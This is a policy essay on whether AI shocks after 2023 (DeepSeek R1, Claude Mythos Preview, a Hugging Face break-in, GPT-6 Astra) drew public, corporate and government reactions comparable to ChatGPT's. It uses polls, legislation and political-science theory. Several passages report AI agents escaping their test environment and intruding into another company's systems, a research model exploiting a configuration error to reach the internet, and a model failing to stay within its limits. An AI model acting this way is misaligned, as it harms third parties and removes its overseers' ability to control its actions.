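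Peters and Hogwood also noticed that Downs did not make clear when the government responds. The alarm may pass without effect if people realise the costs before the government acts. If they realise them afterwards, the government has already responded to the alarm by creating agencies with staff and budgets, which do not close by themselves when interest declines. The British and American AI safety institutes have lasted for this reason. Their renaming is close to what Peters and Hogwood call *succession*, the replacement of one organisation by another that deals with a similar problem. Biden's executive order is instead a case of *termination*.

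One reason to forecast governments' reactions separately from the public's is that officials whose job is to test AI models will test the next one whether or not it is in the news, even if bored voters have stopped reading about AI. A later breakthrough could therefore alarm the public less than ChatGPT did and still get a faster technical response from government, although these officials can't pass laws.

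### When repeated disasters lead to action

Repetition can also strengthen a response. In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as *focusing events*, sudden calamities that make citizens and policymakers pay more attention to a problem. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most focusing events changed which issues dominated a policy field. They could also mobilise interest groups, some trying to widen the debate and others to contain it.

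Birkland's comparison of two accidents suggests when a shock leads to a law. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska, causing damage that was easy to see. Birkland argues that public outrage ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill legislation. Ten years earlier, part of a reactor core had melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The effects were intangible, nuclear power already divided politicians sharply, and the policy results were less concrete. Because the accidents differed in both respects, comparing them can't show whether the invisible harm or the political division mattered more. AI was not politically divisive in 2023 but is in 2026, so a shock whose harm is hard to see could resemble Three Mile Island more than ChatGPT did.

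Disasters don't build up pressure by themselves. In a lecture on his research, Birkland compares what witnesses told Congress about earthquakes and about hurricanes. After a disaster, both groups talked mainly about relief for the victims. Without a recent disaster, earthquake witnesses talked about the national programme for reducing earthquake damage, while hurricane witnesses still talked about relief. People kept working on earthquake prevention between disasters, so they had proposals ready when the next earthquake struck. In his later book, *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland similarly describes learning after a disaster as dependent on experience accumulated from earlier ones.

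### Which shocks would still get a reaction?

Whether people dismiss a new shock or react more strongly than before depends most on how it compares with earlier shocks and whether it causes visible harm. A shock that is much stronger than earlier ones, or different in kind, can overcome both habituation and a moving baseline. Visible harm makes earlier warnings look justified and gives campaigners examples to cite.

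| | People see little harm | People see clear harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar to earlier shocks** | The weakest reaction, for example to a slightly better chatbot | Reactions may grow with each case, for example if AI agents keep breaking into companies |
| **Much stronger or different in kind** | A burst of attention, with less effect on beliefs about risk | The strongest reaction, for example to the first AI accident with many victims |

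These predictions are drawn by analogy from evidence about weather, accidents and laboratory reflexes. They imply that without the fifth condition, another ChatGPT would cause a weaker reaction, while a visibly harmful event could cause a stronger one than 2023 would suggest. The 2023 episode belongs in the lower left of the table, because ChatGPT was new in kind but had harmed few people by the time the warnings came. Concern rose that year, so novelty without much visible harm can change opinions at least once.

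Novelty also has a disadvantage for those who want regulation. One oil spill resembles another, so each new spill adds to the case for the same law. A chatbot that drives someone to despair, a hacking agent and a wave of lay-offs are all AI shocks, but they require different laws and alarm different people. Each may be new enough to get attention without adding to the case for the laws that the others require. Someone has to persuade the public that these shocks are part of one problem, and in 2026 many more organisations are trying to do that, or to prevent it, than when ChatGPT came out.

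## Did later AI shocks draw the same reaction?

Four AI shocks since 2023 were big enough to compare with ChatGPT and GPT-4. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but kept it from the public. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and in September OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. (GPT-5 disappointed many users but caused no comparable alarm.) Most of the five conditions behind the 2023 reaction had lapsed by January 2025, and none fully held in 2026. If these shocks still drew a strong reaction, the conditions weren't necessary for one.

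### From DeepSeek to Astra

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and it came close to OpenAI's best public model of that kind in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek said it had trained the underlying model for a few million dollars. Anyone could download R1 or use it for free in an app, which became the most popular free app in Apple's American store within a week. On 27 January, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, lost nearly $600 billion in market value, a record for a single day.

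By then the public knew about AI, many people had tried a chatbot, and ChatGPT had already been at least as big a shock. The political parties were beginning to take sides. The fourth condition still held in its narrow form, because nobody in the industry had yet set up a fund to defeat politicians who wanted to regulate AI.

DeepSeek's R1 drew a great deal of attention, but it pushed American companies and officials to move faster, whereas the warnings of 2023 had been calls for caution. Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. Altman said OpenAI would bring some releases forward, and at the end of January 2025 the company gave free users a reasoning model. Some governments imposed binding limits within weeks, mostly because they worried about where users' data went. Italy's data protection authority blocked the DeepSeek app, as it had blocked ChatGPT in 2023, and Australia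 banned it from government devices. R1 had no visible effect on concern about AI in Pew's surveys.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Before ChatGPT, systems that the public couldn't try had drawn little notice, but officials noticed this one. Anthropic and the White House then met, and an executive order followed by early July, though it did not cover biological weapons or loss of control over AI systems. An advocate who briefed ministers' staff in Europe recalls that the staff took the hacking risk more seriously afterwards but still asked whether the rest was hype. Pew's survey in late June suggests that the American public hardly reacted.

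The break-in at Hugging Face differed from the other three shocks because it had a victim and involved no new product. OpenAI's agents left their test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. The fifth condition had lapsed in that people had lived through several AI shocks, but none had been of this kind.

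Astra was both a breakthrough and a product release. OpenAI rated it the company's first model to reach the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework, then began rolling it out on 3 September. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, so most users got a better assistant without the abilities that worried OpenAI.

| Shock | Conditions that still held | Public opinion | Media attention | Company conduct | Government action |
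|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and GPT-4, 2022–2023 | All five, some only in part | Concern up 14 points | AI articles up about sixfold | Voluntary commitments, no pause | Executive order, some state laws (binding); EU deal |
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Industry not yet organised, in part | No visible change | Intense, about China and share prices | Faster releases | Limits on the app in several countries (binding) |
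| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None fully | No visible change | Mostly about hacking | Restricted release | Narrow executive order (binding on agencies) |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | None fully | Belief in danger flat | Reached people who don't follow AI | Partial training pauses | Many bills, none passed |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | None fully | Negative views up 3 points, perhaps by chance | Most people followed the calls to slow down | Limits on hacking abilities; a successor shelved | White House accord, US–China channel (not binding) |

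"None fully" means that some of the 2023 conditions still held in part. AI was still a low priority for most voters, and positions on it were only partly tied to party. In a Pew Research Center survey conducted from 6 to 12 July, just before the break-in became public, 51 percent of American adults said they agreed with neither party on AI policy. The last two rows share some entries because companies and governments were responding to both events by September.

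### The pauses that didn't happen in 2023

Two companies paused in 2026. A pause after a later shock of similar size had looked unlikely, because no laboratory paused in 2023, when most of the five conditions seemed to favour a strong response.

OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). For two weeks, it paused the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks.

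OpenAI stopped again in September, pausing frontier model training after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start at 20 September. OpenAI also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Astra's successor, because the model did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests.

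OpenAI's two pauses fell well short of the six-month, industry-wide halt that the pause letter had asked for. They lasted about 25 days in total and covered only part of the company's work, and OpenAI decided when each would end. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, found several weaknesses in the company's safeguards during a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

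The motive for a pause was different too. In 2023 campaigners asked companies to stop because future systems might be dangerous, and any company that agreed would have fallen behind the others. In 2026 some of OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment, and the company has since told more than 100 organisations about the agents' unauthorised activity. A company in that position has reasons to stop even if nobody asks, such as its legal liability and the risk to its own systems. The five conditions have little to do with those reasons. So the 2026 pauses don't show that public alarm can stop a laboratory, and a breakthrough that worked as its developers intended might not lead to a pause.

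This time, calls for a slower pace also came from inside the industry. Employees of AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed that laboratories let outside evaluators work inside them, that companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic immediately committed to hosting the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Neither promise covered coordination, which is the hard part because a company that slows down alone gives its rivals time to catch up.

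### Governments in the summer and autumn of 2026

| Date (2026) | Event | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| 16 Jul | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | (shock) |
| 23 Jul | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act | No, still a bill |
| 3 Sep | OpenAI begins to release Astra | (shock) |
| September | California adopts several AI laws | Yes, in California |
| 25 Sep | The United States announces a channel with China for AI incidents, and a regular dialogue | No |
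| 29 Sep | President Trump and six technology executives sign an accord on AI safety | No |
| 9 Nov | Senate votes 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits and data centres' electricity costs | No, not yet passed |
| 16 Nov | Commerce Department restricts the renting of advanced chips abroad by Chinese AI developers | Yes |

The accord resembles the White House commitments of July 2023, even though the president then wanted legislation and the current one speaks of "self-policing". AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as focused on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, while leaving regulation possible. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it.

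The accord came 75 days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, sooner than the 2023 commitments, which came 129 days after GPT-4's release. Biden's executive order came 230 days after the release, and the same interval after the disclosure would end on 3 March 2027. By early December 2026, 141 days had passed. At the same point after GPT-4's release, Washington's response consisted of hearings and voluntary commitments, so it is too early to say that the federal response to the break-in is weaker. But Biden's administration had announced in July 2023 that it was drafting an order, and Trump opposes binding safety rules, so a similar order may not follow.

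State law is firmer than the accord, because Illinois's SB 315 and California's September laws bind the companies they cover. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* (2026) lists both states among the five whose laws will probably keep setting the standard companies must meet. The summer's shocks may have had little to do with these laws. California's legislature normally stops accepting new bills in February, and Illinois's main session ends in May, so legislators had probably drafted most of them before the break-in. The break-in may still have won some votes or persuaded a governor to sign. As with the EU AI Act in 2023, the binding measures came from work already under way.

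#### Bills in Congress

By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The number alone means little, since Congress had 181 AI-related bills in 2023 and passed no comprehensive law. The bills' contents are more informative, and *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes the main ones.

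Several bills responded directly to the break-in soon after it happened, whereas legislators in 2023 were mostly asking what a new technology might do. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut their systems down, and would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. A 26 July comment on Leong's essay already attributes the bill to Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. A bill by Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' operators and developers.

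The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act had circulated a draft in early June, before the disclosure. A safety group criticised that draft for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call. The version they introduced a week after the disclosure would require developers to report incidents and undergo independent audits, and would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that presented "an imminent catastrophic risk". Bernie Sanders and the Democrat Greg Casar went further in September, proposing to ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists.

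Congress had passed none of these bills by 4 December. AP found no clear consensus on what a final law should contain, or on whether it should override state rules. The bill the Senate advanced on 9 November, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, deals with permits and electricity bills and wouldn't make models safer. The clearest loss since the election is the FRONTIER Act's ban on stricter state rules, which the act's Democratic sponsor has dropped. Lau and colleagues cite a report that her new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

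Members of Congress have also prepared for the next incident. A new House AI safety caucus plans to assess the causes of AI failures as they happen and advise Congress. It has more than two dozen members and is led by two Democrats and a Republican. Democratic committee leaders have asked five companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. The request is not binding, but from January a committee chair with subpoena power will be harder to ignore.

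The Commerce Department's rule on renting chips, the only binding federal step in the table after the election, had a different cause. It came during a scandal over Nvidia's sales to China, which also led members of both parties to seek chip restrictions in the annual defence bill. Both parties want to keep advanced chips from China, so officials could act without first agreeing about the dangers of AI.

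### What people believed before and after

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in October 2026, 62 percent of Americans said that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity, about the same as in August 2025. Mythos Preview, the break-in and Astra all fell between the two readings. (In the poll that the Center for AI Safety cited in May 2023, 61 percent thought AI threatened humanity's future, though the question was worded differently.)

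Other poll questions asked before and after a shock mostly show the same pattern. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in late September that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which the pollster called little changed since March. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll on AI's effect on society. The exception is a Gallup question about jobs, which Saad describes in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026).

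| Question | Before | After | Shocks in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew) | 51%, Aug 2024 | 50%, Jun 2025 | DeepSeek R1 |
| More concerned than excited (Pew) | 50%, Jun 2025 | 52%, Jun 2026 | Mythos Preview |
| AI could get out of control and endanger humanity (Reuters/Ipsos) | about the same, Aug 2025 | 62%, Oct 2026 | Mythos Preview, break-in, Astra |
| More harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | little different, Mar 2026 | 53%, Sep 2026 | Mythos Preview, break-in, Astra |
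| Negative effect on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36%, Aug 2026 | 39%, Sep 2026 | Astra |
| Worried that technology will make own job obsolete (Gallup, workers) | 20%, Aug 2025 | 27%, Aug 2026 | Mythos Preview, break-in |
| Technology is the country's main problem (Gallup) | under 0.5%, May–Jul 2026 | 1%, Aug–Sep 2026 | Break-in, Astra |

The share of respondents with a negative view of AI's effect on society rose 3 points to its highest level since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March, but the rise could be noise. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August poll was about as large, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly 4 points.

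A ceiling effect doesn't easily explain why answers to this question changed so little. Only 39 percent thought AI's effect was negative and 11 percent thought it was positive. The other half were unsure or gave no answer, so many people could still have become alarmed. Perhaps they had heard the news but not connected it with their own lives. That would fit Quinnipiac's finding that 52 percent worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33 percent worried more about autonomous agents doing harm.

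Support for slowing down was high, though the measured level depends on the pollsters' methods. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 percent said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13 percent said it would be a bad thing. Quinnipiac offered four options. Thirty percent chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent chose slowing down, for a total of 77 percent. But nearly a third of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents took no side. Among those who did, 81 percent favoured slowing down, close to Quinnipiac's 77 percent. We have no earlier reading for either question, so we can't tell how much of this support the shocks created.

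Workers' fear for their own jobs did rise, which is the closest these polls come to a repeat of 2023. According to dpa-AFX's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs To Technology*, the share of college graduates who worried that technology would make their jobs obsolete rose from 8 percent in 2021 to 20 percent in 2023. It then stayed roughly level until 2025 and rose by 6 points to 25 percent in August 2026. Workers' worry about ordinary lay-offs and pay cuts was largely stable over that last year, so gloom about the economy alone doesn't explain the increase.

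The break-in is an unlikely cause, because an accountant would learn little about her own job from the hacking of a company. Among workers under 45, 34 percent were worried, compared with 19 percent of older workers, and dpa-AFX mentions signs of weaker hiring for junior staff in the jobs most exposed to AI. More capable tools at work are a more likely explanation than any single event.

### Did AI become a higher priority?

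Polls suggest that the AI shocks of 2026 did not change what people believed about AI, except on jobs. The shocks may have made AI more important to people, but that is harder to show.

In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 percent said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. That shows awareness, but the Gallup question on the country's main problem is the only one in the table that measures priority. The share naming AI there rose only slightly, equivalent to going from fewer than five people to about ten in a sample of about a thousand.

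The exit poll is hard to compare with an earlier survey of senior congressional staff, though its evidence seems much stronger. In the exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. In April, only 6 percent of the staff had expected the subject to be among voters' top three issues, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). But the staff were guessing about voters and could name only three issues, while the exit poll had no such limit. Staff who left AI out may also have been right, since *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top issues just before the election.

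Opposition to data centres also came before the summer's shocks. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported in May that seven in ten Americans opposed one in their local area and 48 percent were strongly opposed. According to Talking Points Memo, the November ballot measures ranged from a 180-day moratorium in Maine to an outright ban in Ohio. Given the earlier opposition, they would probably have passed without any break-in. In January, before all three shocks of 2026, Blue Rose had already found that AI was gaining importance faster than any other issue. AI's priority was probably rising, but we can't attribute much of the rise to the shocks.

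The change was clearer among politicians. They wrote bills about AI agents within weeks of the break-in, started a caucus to handle the next incident, and talked about AI in their campaigns. On election day, Curi (2026) wrote in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that a niche policy debate was becoming a wedge issue. But most television and digital ads by the two rival AI networks avoided the subject, which suggests neither side's strategists thought it would win many votes. By one campaigner's count, made before the break-in, 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, compared with a handful in early 2023. So politicians were already becoming more interested, and the shocks gave them something specific to act on.

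### Why the comparison is imperfect

None of the four shocks was closely comparable to ChatGPT's release. The reaction to DeepSeek's release centered on rivalry with China, the public never got access to Mythos Preview, and the break-in was an incident rather than a breakthrough. Astra is the most similar, but it arrived while people were still arguing about the break-in. We can't infer from a strong response to an incident that a harmless breakthrough would get one, or from the weak public reaction to Mythos Preview how people would respond to a model they could use.

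The shocks of 2026 also overlapped. OpenAI's pauses, the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned of extinction, Amodei's essay and Astra's release all fell within about five weeks. The September Reuters/Ipsos poll came after all of these except OpenAI's second pause, which began the day the poll ended, so it can't be used to separate their effects. The overlap may have strengthened the response, because journalists could present each new event as part of a pattern, or weakened it, because each event took coverage from the others.

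An election was also close, which gave candidates a reason to speak about AI that they hadn't had in 2023. It also put the House in recess until November, so Congress had little chance to act quickly, however alarmed its members were. The election result is weak evidence about the shocks themselves. CBS News (2026) described the election as a referendum on Trump, driven largely by the economy. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that super PACs favouring the AI industry struggled to turn their money into victories. But many other allies of the president's party had the same difficulty.

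The choice of cases is also biased, because we remember these four for the reactions they got. A large gain in ability that few people noticed would not be on the list. The list therefore makes it look as if later shocks reliably get a response, although GPT-5 shows that they don't.

### Which conditions could a strong response do without?

The cases can still show that some conditions were not necessary. If a strong response occurred without a condition, that kind of response does not require it, regardless of other factors.

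None of the five conditions was necessary for companies to react. OpenAI and Anthropic went further in 2026 than any laboratory had in 2023, even though the public was by then well informed and used to chatbots, the parties disagreed, and the industry had a large political fund. This result applies to companies whose own systems have got out of control, which may be the only case where it matters much.

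R1 and the break-in both drew a lot of attention, so an AI event can do that even when the public is already familiar with AI and chatbots. R1's app was hardly the first chatbot for most people who downloaded it. An event also doesn't have to be the first shock to draw attention, although both of these were different in kind from ChatGPT. The break-in drew attention even though it gave people nothing to try.

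Later AI shocks have led to bipartisan bills and an executive order, but not yet to broad federal rules. Members of both parties wrote bills together after the break-in, so this kind of cooperation does not require an issue free of party associations, and the industry's money did not prevent it. Trump's executive order after Mythos Preview shows that an administration opposed to regulation may still act on a narrow danger such as hacking. Broad federal rules may need either agreement between the parties or an industry with less power to block them, as well as more time than has passed since July.

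No later shock raised general public concern about AI by anything like the 14 points of 2023, so the comparison can't show that any of the five conditions is unnecessary for such a rise. R1's release does show that the fourth condition, a poorly organised industry, is not enough by itself for a shock to change public opinion. When R1 came out, the industry still had no fund for fighting regulation, yet concern did not rise.

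## Do the five conditions reinforce or offset each other?

The effects of public attention, party conflict and organised lobbying probably depend on one another. If so, a forecaster can't reliably start from the 2023 response and adjust it for one condition at a time, subtracting one amount for the lobby and another for the division between the parties. Nor can a forecaster use the later shocks to isolate the effect of any one condition.

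Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bill on AI safety has these chances of passing:

| | No organised lobby | Organised lobby |
|---|---|---|
| Few people follow the bill | 20% | 5% |
| Many people follow the bill | 40% | 35% |

The lobby lowers the chance by 15 points when few people follow the bill, and attention raises it by 20 points when there is no lobby. Applying both adjustments to the starting 20 percent gives 25 percent. The chance in the table is 35 percent because the lobby loses most of its power when many people follow the bill. If the parties also took opposite sides and the chance fell from 35 to 10 percent, the 25 percent estimate would be too high instead of too low.

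### Does attention weaken the lobby?

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper (2011), in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, studied how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan made their rules on hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. Takeovers can cost many people their jobs, but the public rarely followed the subject, and parties and legislatures mostly left the rules to organised managers. He concludes in the last chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, that "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

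Influence of this kind is easy to miss. *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, retells the story of a Dutch committee that seemed to have failed. The committee left companies' takeover defences in place, which was what the managers who dominated it wanted most.

Culpepper thinks managers' influence comes from their lobbying capacity and legislators' deference, and much less from campaign donations. The AI industry already had that deference in May 2023, when senators asked Altman how to regulate his own company. Its super PACs came later and attract much more public attention. Candidates won votes by attacking the super PACs' money, so the industry's election spending may have drawn attention to issues on which it would have done better if the public had ignored them.

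Mark Smith's work, as summarised in American Affairs, offers broader evidence for the theory. He examined well over two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position and found that the Chamber, one of the biggest spenders on lobbying, tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. But popular positions probably win more often whoever holds them, so this finding doesn't show how much attention itself contributed.

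If Culpepper is right, the growth of the AI lobby since 2023 matters most for rules that get little public attention. Data centres already get a lot of attention, and local voters have restricted them almost wherever they could. But hardly anyone outside the field has a view on how often auditors should inspect an AI company. A breakthrough might draw enough attention to get a law passed, but that attention would probably have faded by the time officials wrote the detailed rules, while the companies would still be lobbying.

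Ten years later, in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, Culpepper (2021) reconsidered the theory in light of the rise of populist parties. Business can still win a noisy fight if it is united. Swiss business associations helped turn voters against an inheritance tax by presenting it as a threat to small firms, although they lost popular votes on immigration and executive pay. Divided companies are weaker. After the financial crisis, once it was clear that the British government would impose harsh reforms on large banks, each bank fought for terms that suited its own structure. A government could also impose harsh reforms on AI companies, now that some of their leaders fund opposite sides.

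Attention does less to reduce what political scientists call *structural power*, the influence a business has because the economy depends on it. Irish governments of different parties have looked after American technology firms because the country's growth relies on them. AI investment may give American companies similar protection. In ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, an interview after the July break-in, Anton Leicht argued that no politician would pass a measure that crashed the stock market while they were in office. That constraint was weaker in 2023, when much less money depended on AI.

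### Party conflict brings attention but not votes

When party leaders disagree about AI, journalists have a conflict to report and candidates have a reason to talk about AI. Party coding can therefore raise attention, which should weaken the lobby. But a federal law needs votes from both parties, and a politician who helps the other party pass one gives up a campaign issue.

In Congress, party conflict and lobbying reinforce each other. A minority can block a bill, and Republicans' loyalty to the president gives the industry part of that minority before it lobbies anyone. In a state that one party controls, the two conditions can offset each other, because the governing party doesn't need its opponents' votes and has a reason to publicly oppose the companies. The same breakthrough could therefore lead to strict state laws but no federal law.

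In Culpepper's account, attention restrains business because voters learn from the news what their government is doing. But if Republicans and Democrats follow different outlets, they may hear about different events. Each party's voters could then pay close attention to AI without putting the same pressure on Congress.

High attention also affects the content of laws. *Seductive Salience* (Leicht, 2026) argues that politicians attach a prominent issue to causes they already have. Bernie Sanders fits AI into his campaign against corporations, and Josh Hawley into his campaign against big technology companies. The fate of an AI bill may then depend more on inflation or the public mood than on what AI systems do.

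Leicht therefore thinks attention works well for stopping laws and badly for writing precise ones. His example is the defeat of the proposed ban on state AI regulation. Artists in Nashville and people on Steve Bannon's show who feared extinction could all oppose the ban without agreeing on anything else. The coalition began to split when the question became what Congress should do instead.

Together, the two arguments suggest that a breakthrough would make it harder for companies to get the rules they want, without making it much easier for safety advocates to get theirs. Simple measures, such as a moratorium on building data centres, would have the best chance of passing. One exception is the oil-spill law that followed the Exxon Valdez, but Congress had already been arguing over it for years.

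### How the 2023 episode changed its successors

The conditions also have a common cause. ChatGPT introduced the public to AI, gave many people their first chance to use such a system, and became the shock to which people compare later ones. A later breakthrough therefore could not happen under the same conditions.

The response to ChatGPT and GPT-4 then helped to end the other two conditions. Biden's executive order gave Trump an AI policy he could promise to cancel. The order also drew lobbyists to the White House while officials were preparing it, and the state bills led part of the industry to seek a federal override. According to Fortune, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had supported the ten-year ban on state rules. Leading the Future followed less than two months after the Senate rejected the ban, and its rival, Public First, came later.

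Some of this would have happened after a quieter 2023. An industry growing as fast as AI would hire lobbyists anyway, and Trump also cancelled many of Biden's orders on other subjects. Still, the response to one shock can change the conditions for the next, and the effect depends on the response. Leicht observed in 2024 that California's SB 1047 had left an energised opposition, while Britain's safety commitments had mostly survived a change of government. A forecast of the reaction to the breakthrough after next would have to include the reaction to the next one.

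### Did advocates misuse the first policy window?

In December 2024, Leicht called the first policy window too small and argued that using it for binding rules had drawbacks that would outlast the gains. The opponents of SB 1047 now knew each other and which arguments worked, so they would need no time to organise again. Many had kept opposing the bill even after its sponsor made concessions.

Advocates had also used the danger of AI-designed pathogens to make AI risk concrete, and some officials came to see that danger as more urgent than was justified. When later evidence suggested that current models posed only a limited biological risk, officials trusted those advocates less. Leicht would have used the window to fund safety institutes and protect them in law, so that their recommendations would carry weight in the next one.

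Leicht has turned out to be partly right. The opposition returned with far more money, and the institutes survived. But California and New York passed milder safety laws despite that opposition, so the first attempt didn't prevent later laws. Leicht also said in ChinaTalk that when Mythos Preview appeared, the US government had neither the capacity nor the expertise to respond with a light touch. That fits poorly with his 2024 praise of the safety institutes for building expertise, though an institute's expertise may be of little use if senior officials don't consult it.

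In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht (2026) expects another window right after the midterms and before the next primaries. After the break-in, he predicted that politicians would mostly avoid AI until November, then feel in 2027 that they had to do something. He was wrong about data centres, which came up throughout the campaign, but closer to right on safety, which even the two AI networks mostly left out of their ads. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* (2026) also expects substantial change, and calls both the near-absence of federal rules and a strict pause politically unsustainable.

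He doubts that safety will move voters, because hacking seems abstract to most people and a loss of control frightening enough to move them might already be a catastrophe. He would rather the industry and its critics settle the technical rules quietly. But in September, Leicht and Singer (2026) wrote in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that slowing down would require an agreed standard, a way to check compliance and the government's consent. Leicht thought Congress was unlikely to act in time.

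#### The case for using every window fully

Building institutions for a later opportunity makes sense only if one comes. If dangerous systems could arrive within a few years, advocates may never again get as much attention as they had in 2023, and leaving that opportunity unused is worse than strengthening the opposition. Leicht accepts this reasoning and wrote that anyone who thought 2023 was the only opportunity should, if anything, have pushed harder.

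*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of a think tank, applies this argument to the present. According to the essay, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 opened a brief window while policymakers still worried about the wrong risks. It reports that American AI safety has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and that in 2023 industry had seven times as many meetings on AI with the European Commission as civil society did. The author admits a conflict of interest, since the think tank does this kind of advocacy. The ratios show that advocates are outnumbered, but they don't measure how much an additional advocate would achieve.

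Some people who share this urgency doubt that another breakthrough like ChatGPT would be enough. They expect the next big opportunity for action to follow a serious accident, and want plans and staff ready for it.

#### Did public support lack only salience?

A third view is that the public was on the advocates' side from the beginning. Elmore recalls that a pause polled well after the 2023 letter, and that the experts she consulted agreed but said the issue wasn't salient. If so, a later shock has to make people care enough to act on what they already think, but it doesn't have to persuade many of them.

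She sees signs that this is happening. She writes that Americans now rank AI danger above abortion or guns, and that the White House used export controls in 2026 to cut off access to Claude Fable, which she calls a partial pause. But AI was still well down the list in Pew's October poll, and according to ChinaTalk, the administration accepted Fable's release once it was satisfied with the filters that block dangerous requests.

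Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), agrees that the support is real and says it helped defeat the ban on state rules. But he thinks politicians took it seriously because it looked spontaneous, and that an organised movement would let opponents dismiss it as manufactured. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) argues instead that a broader base may be the only way for the field to get what it wants. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) also favours mobilising the public, but by focusing on concrete harms, because direct talk of extinction seems unlikely to build a movement.

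In 2026 majorities favoured slowing AI down, but Congress still passed no safety law. Elmore could answer that AI remained a low priority for voters, and the polls would support her. But her view is hard to disprove if every failure counts as evidence that AI mattered too little to voters. A better test would be a year in which voters ranked AI near the top of their concerns and Congress still did nothing.

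### Conditions missing from the list

The five conditions describe the public, the parties and the industry. They leave out the people who were ready to respond in 2023.

*Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023), an online debate, opens with the question of why nobody had prepared plans for persuading the public. A commenter from the Center for AI Safety replied that he had foreseen a surge of interest in 2022, moved from technical work to outreach, and held back a finished paper for months until GPT-4 came out. Another commenter credited two decades of groundwork. A third, who worked at an AI company, had not expected attention to rise so suddenly and wished the field had had bigger proposals ready.

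Without these people and well-known scientists willing to sign their statements, many officials might have taken ChatGPT as proof that AI was useful and easy to control, and Britain might have held a summit on innovation instead of safety.

A later response should be faster in this respect, because more experts are already speaking. Leicht and Singer report that nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies signed the 2026 statement on pacing. *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI* (Hendrix, 2026) describes Altman, Amodei and Bengio addressing the UN Security Council in September 2026. The industry and its allies also have more people ready to answer such experts, so officials will probably hear conflicting advice sooner than they did in 2023.

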